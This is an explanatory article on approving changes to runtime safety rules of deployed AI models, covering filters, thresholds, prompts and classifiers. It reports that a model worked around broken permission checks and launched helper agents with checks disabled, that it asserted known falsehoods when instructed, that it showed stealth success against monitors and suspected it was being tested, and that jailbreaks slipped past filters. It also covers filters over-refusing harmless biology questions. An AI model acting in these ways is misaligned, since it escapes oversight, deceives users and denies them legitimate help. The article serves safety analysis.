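# Approving changes to the runtime safety rules of deployed AI systems

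## What runtime safety rules are and how changes get approved

A deployed AI system is a trained model plus the software and instructions around it. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and changing them takes further training. Runtime safety rules are anything outside the main model's weights that limits what the deployed system accepts, says or does. They include filters that stop certain requests, cut-off scores that set how readily a filter fires, standing instructions on how to behave, and limits on which tools the model can use. Developers can change these rules without changing the model, and sometimes do so within weeks of a launch.

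Such rules can have as large an effect as a new model. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, offers one set of weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted organisations, while Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra filters on cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results published with the release, Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, because its filters consistently triggered during the hacking tests and redirected the work to Opus 4.8. In principle, somebody at Anthropic could therefore turn the public product into the restricted one without any training.

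Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a developer puts it through full model review, which comprises all the evaluations and sign-offs the developer requires. Developers change rules more often than they can run that process. This raises three questions: how developers should approve rule changes, which changes may skip full review, and whether changing a rule is less risky than changing the weights.

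### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user uploads a compiled program to Fable 5.1 and asks it to find the security holes. An input filter checks the request first. Anthropic's has two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separately trained language model then uses the escalated conversation and the probe's result to decide whether to block it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The developer can replace the probe or the language model, change the score at which either one triggers, or change the list of forbidden tasks. Anthropic changed the list between Fable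 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer filters allow searches for flaws in source code, which mostly help defenders, but still block the same searches in compiled programs, so they would block this request.

A request that passes reaches the model along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Rewording the prompt requires no training, and the wording matters a good deal. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with the real-time filters switched off. With no system prompt, 94.67% of its responses were harmless. On the company's consumer site, with a system prompt that included safety instructions, 99.53% were harmless. Failures thus fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt and better with one.

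The model then works on its answer, and in many products it also searches files, runs code or calls other software. Tool permissions set which tools it can use and which actions need a person's consent. An engineer can add or withdraw a permission without changing the model's weights, but permissions depend on the code that enforces them. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

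An output filter examines the answer before or while the user sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two guardrails at the ride-hailing company Uber. One validates each request before it reaches a customer-facing agent, and the other validates the final response. Neither inspects the agent's intermediate actions, so tool permissions have to check those. The conversation waits while each guardrail runs, so the rules must be simple enough to check quickly.

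The last stage is fallback, in which a weaker model answers in place of the one that the filters stopped. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8. The choice of substitute is a runtime rule, but the provider, the company that builds and serves the model, does not always control it. In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default and users can turn it off. Through the programming interface, fallback is off until the deployer, the customer that builds a product on the model, configures it. Until then, a blocked request ends with a notice of why the model stopped. Either the provider or the deployer can therefore change what a blocked user sees.

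### Four kinds of rule

*Fixed patterns and permissions* are the most predictable. A signature, for instance, flags text of a known form, and a permission allows or refuses an action outright. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced one such rule in September 2026, under which new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the transcript of the model's earlier thinking. The rule is meant to hinder distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities. An engineer can read such a rule and work out whom it will affect. Anthropic could say in advance that a small number of customers would need to adjust their integrations once the rule reached existing accounts.

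*Written instructions that a model interprets* include system prompts and plain-language policies. Uber's guardrails rely on lists of allowed and forbidden requests, with entries that describe meaning because no one can list every phrasing. A new entry is easy to read, but its effect is harder to predict because it depends on how a model understands the entry and on the other entries. Pal and colleagues found that where the two lists overlap, they give the classifier conflicting evidence, so the system looks for overlaps and resolves them. The lists also have to change with the product, because a new tool or prompt changes what counts as a legitimate request. To find requests that a list's first draft missed, Uber runs the guardrail in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. On the team's own benchmark, the whole design let through 4.7% of the requests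 it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a generic guardrail built on a language model.

A *numerical threshold* is the score at which a filter acts. Changing it trades false blocks, in which the filter stops legitimate requests, against false allows, in which it lets harmful ones through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, and it calls this extra band a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that this would annoy users, so that a jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards) would be more likely to let through harmless requests than dangerous ones. Changing a threshold may be the smallest edit available, but it affects every request the filter scores.

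*Trained safety classifiers* are an awkward fit among the rules because they are also models. A safety classifier is smaller than the model it guards, but it has its own weights, learned from examples. For its hacking filters, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks generated by automated testers. Replacing a classifier therefore puts newly trained weights into service, even though the main model's weights don't change.

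Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept off limits. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Nobody had asked for this change, and it could not have been found by reading the classifier because no written rule produced it.

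A product's name seldom shows which rules are in force. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time customers using the same model could be subject to different filters. Developers also release new weights and new rules together. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2, released that November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic considered the safeguards equally robust. Because that figure compares two whole systems, it cannot show how much of the drop came from the filters and how much from a different model producing different text.

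### What an approval process settles

An approval process determines whether a change goes ahead, who can authorise it, what evidence that person needs, how quickly it can take effect and how to undo it. Organisations that run large computer systems have dealt with these matters for decades as part of IT service management, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to runtime safety rules. The US Internal Revenue Service's *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026) gives official definitions and follows ITIL 4, a widely used handbook for the field.

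A normal change is individually assessed and authorised before release. A standard change is a "pre-authorized, low-risk change that follows an established and approved change model". A change model is a predefined way of making a repeatable change. "Pre-authorised change" is a clearer term, since "standard" could easily suggest the ordinary case. An emergency change is expedited because it resolves a serious incident or prevents significant disruption.

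The IRS requires different people or roles to propose, assess, authorise, implement and validate a change, so that nobody controls the whole process. The evidence for approving a change is a documented assessment of its operational, technical, security and business impact. Ordinary changes wait for a scheduled deployment window, and each one needs a tested way to return to the previous version. Emergency changes still need authorisation, but the IRS relaxes the timing and some of the separation of roles. Staff do as much of the assessment as they can before the change, complete the rest later, and then hold a formal review.

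For an AI system, the scheme might pre-authorise an addition to a blocklist if it follows a set template and passes a fixed set of tests. A rewritten system prompt would be a normal change, and a patch for a jailbreak that attackers are already using would be an emergency. The IRS definition of an emergency fits less well, because it covers incidents and disruption of service, and an AI system can give dangerous instructions while running normally. A developer would have to add harm to other people to the definition. Pre-authorisation also assumes that someone can recognise a low-risk change in advance, which is plausible for a fixed permission but much less so for a retrained classifier. Outside authorities can also constrain how a developer classifies changes, since some regulators approve plans for future changes in advance and some laws set their own tests for when a change is significant.

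### What full model review contains

The review of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered seven areas. One was catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and the automation of AI research, which Anthropic evaluates under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The others were cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model pursues unintended aims or misleads people), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and considers the trend across them when it judges the release candidate.

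Much of this takes expert time. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence scored weapons scenarios they had developed with the model, and five biologists with doctorates spent 16 hours in an exercise on engineered crop disease. The outside evaluator METR had access for ten business days to study whether the model could automate AI research. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards with more than 6,500 requests, and another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts.

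Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. More dangerous models need stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was the first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release. The safeguards that leadership approves include runtime rules, so loosening those rules later would change what it approved.

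The depth of a full review already varies somewhat. Anthropic may omit its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, and it presents its argument about alignment risk as a list of differences from the last comprehensive report. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he likes that format and accepts that frequent releases make it more or less necessary. He also fears that a developer can approve each small difference until the original argument no longer holds. That concern applies at least as well to a long series of small filter edits.

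Repeating the whole exercise for every such edit would be very slow. METR's ten business days alone would have taken up most of the 18 days between the export controls and the announcement of the new classifier. Anthropic also changed another rule for Fable 5, replacing the first version of its safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models with one that triggers fallback to an Opus model.

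Much of the repeated testing would also be wasted. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with the safeguards off, so editing a filter cannot change that score. But Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked particular filters at particular settings, so a new classifier or threshold puts their results out of date. Even on launch day, the evidence can come from an earlier version of the rules. For example, the 99.53% harmless rate on the consumer site was measured with a near-final system prompt.

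## How the risk of changing a rule differs from the risk of changing weights

Developers cannot rerun full model review for every rule edit, so they need a reason to believe that a lighter check is safe enough. The usual argument has four premises. People can read a rule before it takes effect, unlike a set of weights. A rule has local effects, so a filter on hacking requests should not affect help with physics homework. An engineer can undo a rule change in minutes. A rule does not change the model's abilities, so the developer's earlier tests of them remain valid. If all four premises are true, a bad rule change is a small, visible mistake that developers can soon correct.

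Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) defend part of this argument in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*. They work at Cisco, whose customers put its guardrails around language models, and they value signatures mainly because an engineer can predict how a new one will change what the system flags. They don't claim this for trained classifiers, which they treat as riskier and release on a separate, slower schedule. The argument may therefore hold for signatures but not for trained classifiers.

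### Reading a rule before it takes effect

The effect of changing a signature is easy to see. Cisco's engineers write their signatures in YARA, a pattern-matching tool originally meant for identifying malware. Before a release, they run the new set over every prompt in their database and inspect how the results differ from those of the old set. A signature always gives the same result for the same text, so the comparison shows exactly which stored prompts the change would affect. It cannot cover requests that nobody has sent yet. The effect of changing a permission is about as easy to see, provided that the code enforcing it works.

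An engineer can tell very little from a threshold alone, because its effect depends on the filter and the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic developed to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set each threshold at the score where the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two systems set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, so one refused nearly twice as often as the other despite having the same target.

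Reviewers can easily misjudge the effect of a written instruction. Its wording is clear, so they may assume that the model will do what it describes and nothing else. With a trained classifier, reviewers can read only the policy that the developer used to generate the training examples. The classifier may not follow that policy closely, and Swanda and colleagues warn that a retrained detector can start blocking an input that the old one let through.

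A readable rule also helps only the people who can see it. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 launched with a covert safeguard that made the model less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. The safeguard did not notify the user or switch to another model. Anthropic soon replaced it with the fallback to an Opus model. Staff could presumably inspect the original safeguard, but customers whose results got worse could not.

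### How far one edit reaches

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, described a prompt edit that had effects well beyond the response length it was meant to control. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was preparing to release, tended to be wordy, so engineers added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One capped the text that the agent writes between tool calls at 25 words. The other capped its final answers at 100 words, except for tasks that needed more detail.

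The engineers tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users were already complaining about Claude Code's quality. While investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

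An instruction about length had made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic already knew that wordiness made Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so in hindsight a strict limit was likely to do some harm. The instruction also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although engineers had written it with Opus 4.7's habits in mind. The size of the harm is less certain, because Anthropic reports the drop on a single evaluation, without a margin of error, and says the instruction hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. The instruction was only two plain sentences, but it passed weeks of testing because the tests did not include the evaluation that would have caught the problem. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

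The same account describes two other faults unrelated to the prompt. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium so that users would wait less. Users found the product less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it released code meant to clear the model's old thinking once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Complaints began in early March, weeks before the length limits existed, so only the 3% drop counts as evidence against prompt edits.

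Filters can also affect tasks they were not meant for. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 tasks for AI agents in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on it, and Fable 5.1, the same model behind stricter filters, scored 55.8%. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the filters intervened. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that none of these tasks is about cybersecurity, although the filters responsible were the cybersecurity ones. The scores alone are not enough to show that the gap is real, although paddo concludes that it is from their standard errors of about two points each. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is nearly three points, and the gap of 5.1 is less than twice that. Anthropic's explanation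 is better evidence, since the company can check which tasks its filters interrupted.

Side effects can even reduce safety. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks switched on measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitute models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. paddo argues that the fallback is the weakest part of the system. In one test against a strong attacker, the filters sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback response rather than from Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. But the filters sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback, so these figures cannot show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. The alignment result avoids that problem because it compares the whole system with Mythos 5.1 alone.

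Signature changes have the most limited effect, since they affect only text that matches the signature. But a pattern that is too common will match a lot of text. Swanda and colleagues cite security vendors whose updates flagged so much harmless material that they broke customers' critical systems. Threshold changes alter the outcome only for requests that score between the old and new settings, so a developer that has kept its scores can count those requests in advance.

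### Undoing a change

Restoring an old rule may take only minutes. Cisco, for example, keeps earlier versions of its guardrails available and can return customers to them at once. But a fault lasts from its release until someone notices it, finds the cause and decides to act. The length limits were in force for four days, the lower reasoning effort for 34, and the bug in clearing old thinking for 15. Anthropic needed over a week to discover and confirm the cause of that bug. The 
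changes overlapped, and each affected different traffic on a different schedule, which made the search harder. The resulting complaints were also difficult at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Reversing a rule change does not undo all of the harm it caused. If a loosened filter lets an attacker obtain working exploit code, the attacker still has the code after the filter is restored. A rollback can also reopen an old vulnerability. For example, returning to the classifier that Anthropic replaced in June 2026 would have restored the bypass that the new classifier closed.

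A provider that has kept its previous model can also undo a change to weights, by serving that model again. This is clumsier than undoing a rule change, partly because some rules depend on the weights. For example, the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that model's own activations. It can't be expected to work on another model's activations without retraining, so the provider has to keep each model together with its matching probe.

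Rule changes can also spread faster than new weights, which makes a rule easy to correct but lets a mistake reach products whose owners have changed nothing. Developers who build on Claude request a model by its identifier, such as claude-fable-5-2, so they have some control over when they move to new weights. But a new filter can take effect behind an identifier they already use.

### What the model could do without the rule

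A rule change leaves the weights alone, but it can change what users can do with the model. Like the 5.1 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. At their launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and it considered Fable 5's performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Anthropic could also remove filters separately. For instance, it planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters still in place.

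ExploitBench gives some idea of what the hacking filters held back. It measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and awards up to 16 flags for progress. iTnews reports that Mythos 5 scored 10.75 and that Opus 4.8, the model that answered when Fable 5's filters fired, scored 5.56. Removing the filters would have raised the hacking ability available to the public from roughly the lower score to the higher one.

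The next version, Mythos 5.1, was better at exploiting software flaws, so its safeguards had more to block. When Anthropic tested the models with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built full exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these were not complete attacks on ordinary users.

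Few single edits would fully turn Fable into Mythos, but the harm a rule change can do depends on what the model could do without the rule. Opus 4.6 had no blocking filters on hacking, whereas taking them off Fable 5 would have removed the protection that made Anthropic willing to release it to the public. The harm also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable 5, so that gap gave attackers little new. Fable 5 would also still have some protection without its filters, because Anthropic trains it to decline dangerous requests.

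The comparison holds for the November 2026 versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, and Mowshowitz notes that the only difference is Mythos 5.2's more permissive safeguards, primarily in biology and cybersecurity. A new complication is that Anthropic limited the model's gains during training in certain skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company puts performance in these areas roughly on a par with Opus 5.5. Because this limit is in the shared weights, editing a filter would not remove it. Fable 5 addressed a similar concern with a runtime safeguard, which someone with the right access could have switched off.

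Some rule changes add new abilities rather than uncovering ones that a filter was hiding. A new tool permission lets the system do things it could not do before, and the gain may be larger for a stronger model. When Anthropic tested models on the card game Slay the Spire, access to a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. Instructions also affect performance. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags when it made a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 in a second set of runs where the test software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Neither the memory nor the prompt changed the weights. Test results therefore apply to the tools and instructions that the testers used, and a large enough change to either can make the results outdated.

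Changing signatures, thresholds or classifiers cannot extend a model's abilities as changing its weights can. It only affects how much of the model's output gets through, although that amount can vary greatly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August 2026 update cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%.

### The retrained classifier

A retrained safety classifier is the hard case because it is as difficult to read as a main model but far more limited in what it can do. Cunningham and colleagues made theirs by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose language model. It works alongside the probe, which multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

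p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are the learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines the two scores, as they stand before conversion into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Retraining the probe or the classifier shifts the final score even if the threshold stays the same. The probe also determines which exchanges reach the classifier, and it escalated about 5.5% of production traffic. If a new probe scores a harmful exchange too low, the classifier never evaluates it.

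Average figures can hide these shifts. When a probe and separately trained classifiers were all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A developer that replaced one of those classifiers with the probe and watched only the overall refusal rate might see no change, while scientists had more harmless requests blocked.

A safety classifier produces a score rather than answers for the user, so the worst a bad one can do is block everything or let everything through. If it lets everything through, users get the unfiltered model, which the developer may already have tested. Retraining a classifier therefore calls for new tests of the filter but not of the main model's abilities. But if the main model builds exploits as reliably as Mythos 5.1, unfiltered access is still very dangerous, even if the developer has tested the model.

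### What only new weights can do

New weights can change behaviour in many unrelated areas at once. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. It declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A system prompt can also influence every response, but an engineer can delete one line and measure the difference, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Engineers have no comparably simple way to remove one effect of training from the weights.

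These comparisons are between whole models, so they probably overstate what a short round of further training would do. Developers can also aim training at particular skills. Anthropic says limiting AI research skills in the 5.2 models did not affect related abilities such as agentic coding.

Training can also add abilities that nobody intended. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task relevant to gene therapy and potentially to the design of dangerous viruses. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. A tool or a prompt can improve a model's performance, but it relies on abilities the model already has.

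Changes to weights can also be harder to test than changes to a signature, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, while a signature treats the same text the same way in a test and in real use. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced a suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. On LinuxArena, one of the company's evaluations of covert capabilities, Mythos 5.1 had a stealth success rate of 22% with thinking switched off and 13.9% with it on. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 15% in both settings, against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview was when that model was deployed.

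Testing also missed the fault in the length limits, but for a simpler reason. The engineers had not run the right evaluation, and they found the fault once they did. Running more evaluations may not help as much with a model that can tell when it is being tested. Prompt edits have some of the same problem. If the model follows a safety instruction more carefully during testing, the instruction could look more effective than it is in use.

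The table compares weights with the four kinds of rule. Speed of spread means how soon a change can reach existing users.

| What changes | Readability | Breadth of effect | Speed of spread | Ease of reversal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very low; developers rely on tests | Potentially every answer | Slower where customers choose when to switch models | Possible if the provider has kept the old model and its matching probes | Dangerous new abilities or behaviour that tests miss |
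| Fixed patterns and permissions | High; engineers can compare old and new signatures on stored prompts | Matching text or a particular action | Fast | Easy | A common pattern stops ordinary work, or a capable model gains a dangerous tool |
| Written instructions | Clear wording, uncertain effect | Potentially every answer, including on unrelated tasks | Fast | Easy once someone finds the line responsible | Safety instructions stop working, or quality falls unnoticed |
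| Thresholds | Clear number; the effect depends on the filter and traffic | Requests that score between the old and new settings | Fast | Easy | The filter stops almost nothing or almost everything |
| Trained safety classifiers | Readable policy, unreadable weights | Any request the classifier scores | Days to weeks under Cisco's process | Easy if the old version is available, but may reopen a hole | The public gets the unfiltered model, or legitimate work stops |

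## Rules made stricter and rules made looser

An edit to any kind of rule can make it stricter, looser or both. The edit makes the rule stricter if it stops some requests or answers that used to get through, and looser if it lets through some that the old rule stopped. Edits that look alike can have opposite effects. Deleting an entry from a blocklist loosens a filter, for example, but deleting an exception tightens it.

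Many edits make a rule stricter in some ways and looser in others. For example, a policy might require a filter to block any request that mentions poison. The filter would miss an attacker who describes the substance without using the word, and it would block a parent asking for help because their child has swallowed poison. If the developer rewords the policy to block help with harming someone with a toxic substance, whatever the user calls it, the filter should stop the attacker and let the parent's request through. Anthropic made a mixed change with Fable 5.1. It began to allow searches for flaws in source code, but chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking filters on average, though some may still have met more blocks than before.

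Moving a filter's threshold always trades false blocks against false allows, but a better policy or a better-trained classifier can reduce both. A developer that reports only a fall in false blocks has therefore not shown whether its filter became more accurate or just more lenient.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but that also helps attackers, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other available tools can find. Benign use includes debugging, patching and analysing logs. At launch, Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers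 to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. The safety margin covered a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

Narrowing the margin loosens the rules. It directly allows only requests that the developer never considered very dangerous, but the margin also helps keep minor jailbreaks from reaching the core harmful tasks. Anthropic judged that none of the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 had reached those tasks, but some might have with a narrower margin. Whoever approves the change therefore has to consider what attackers could reach afterwards, as well as the ordinary requests it allows. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because Anthropic illustrates the margin with diagrams and gives no figure for its width.

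### The case for loosening slowly

A developer can usually correct a filter that wrongly blocks a request, and in the meantime the user can rephrase the question or ask a weaker model. But if a loosened filter lets through an answer it should have blocked, restoring the filter does not take the answer back. On this argument, developers should be free to tighten a rule quickly, on fairly thin evidence, but should loosen it only after careful review.

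US nuclear regulation has a similar asymmetry. Under the rule as it stood in 2012, a plant operator could change its emergency plan without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if it performed and kept an analysis showing that the change did not make the plan less effective. A change that made the plan less effective needed approval first.

Medical regulation suggests that making a rule stricter needs justification too. Makers of drugs and medical devices can put some label changes into effect before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. In 2008, the FDA proposed to clarify that makers could add or strengthen a warning this way only with sufficient evidence of a causal link to the product (Federal Register, 2008). Unnecessary warnings can deter patients from treatment they need, and an AI system that blocks requests unnecessarily can similarly keep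 users from getting help.

### What false blocks cost

Some false blocks do irreversible harm. The parent in the earlier example needs an answer within minutes, as does someone who asks for help during a suicidal crisis, and repairing the filter a week later would be too late for either of them. The known complaints about Fable 5 are milder. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* describes July 2026 posts by users whose school biology questions had triggered the filters, and by a doctor who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Nobody seems to have come to harm, but a filter broad enough to block these questions could easily block urgent ones.

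Blocking security work can also help attackers. Anthropic endorses the security community's view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and responsibly disclose vulnerabilities. If a filter stops a defender from finding a flaw, and an attacker finds it first with another tool and breaks in, restoring the old filter will not undo the break-in.

A filter can also make a service almost useless in one field while the overall figures look fine. Few Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback at launch, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level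 science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Its score on the company's overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The harm from a false block therefore depends heavily on whether another model answers. Constantin also notes reports of sessions that stopped mid-task.

Blocked users may also turn to tools with weaker protections, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business presumably benefits when customers look beyond a single model. One of the posts that NDTV Profit reproduces directed people to a free AI tool for answers about cancer research, vaccines and "natural cures". Neither source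 shows how many people switched or whether they came to harm, but a developer that counts every blocked request as a harm prevented probably overestimates the benefit of its filter.

Requiring a long review for every loosening also makes false blocks harder to correct, because undoing a tightening is itself a loosening. If a developer tightens a filter on Friday and learns on Saturday that it is blocking hospitals, the developer cannot quickly restore the old filter. A sensible exception would let staff restore the previous version without a long review if they do so soon after the tightening, unless the tightening closed a hole that attackers know about.

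### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its developer is considering a tighter filter that would catch 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, but block 0.5% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%.

| Per day | Current filter | Tighter filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 99 | 9 more |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 1 | 9 fewer |
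| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 50,000 | about 40,000 more |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.7 points lower |

The false-block rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but nearly all the traffic is harmless. The tighter filter therefore blocks about 4,400 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Let H be the average harm from letting one harmful request through, and B the average cost of a false block. The tighter filter is worth having if

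9 × H > 40,000 × B

or, roughly, if H is more than 4,400 times B.

If a false block costs a user a dollar's worth of time and annoyance, the tighter filter costs about $40,000 a day. If the harmful requests are for scam emails that take $500 each from their victims, stopping nine more saves only $4,500, so the developer should keep the current filter. If they are for help with a biological weapon that would do $10 billion of damage, the tighter filter is worthwhile even if each request has only a one-in-two-million chance of leading to an attack.

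An average cost of a dollar can hide rare but serious cases. If one in 10,000 of the extra false blocks delays help in a medical emergency, the tighter filter causes four such delays a day. Those delays would strengthen the case against using the filter to stop scam emails, but they probably would not outweigh the risk from the weapon.

H can also change while the filter and the model stay the same. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. The same finding today would be rated zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. A block that was justified at launch may therefore stop being justified as other tools gain the same ability.

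The calculation treats each harmful request as separate, but attackers can try again. If the filter's decisions were independent, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting past the current filter at least once, and about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting past the tighter one. In one of its tests, Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model. With 400 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 98% chance of getting past even the tighter filter at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can ban an account that keeps trying, but a 99% catch rate on single requests is much weaker protection against a persistent attacker than it sounds.

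The same inequality applies to loosening a filter as to tightening it, so the arithmetic does not favour tightening. Going from the tighter filter back to the current one would let through 40,000 more harmless requests and nine more harmful ones. The better reason for caution about loosening is that developers know much less about false allows than about false blocks. Users complain about false blocks, but attackers who get through have good reason to keep quiet, and the worst outcomes are too rare to estimate from experience. Complaints therefore push developers towards loosening. Reviewing looser rules more slowly is a reasonable counterweight where a false allow could contribute to mass casualties, but there is little reason to do so for spam or insults.

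### The biology update of August 2026

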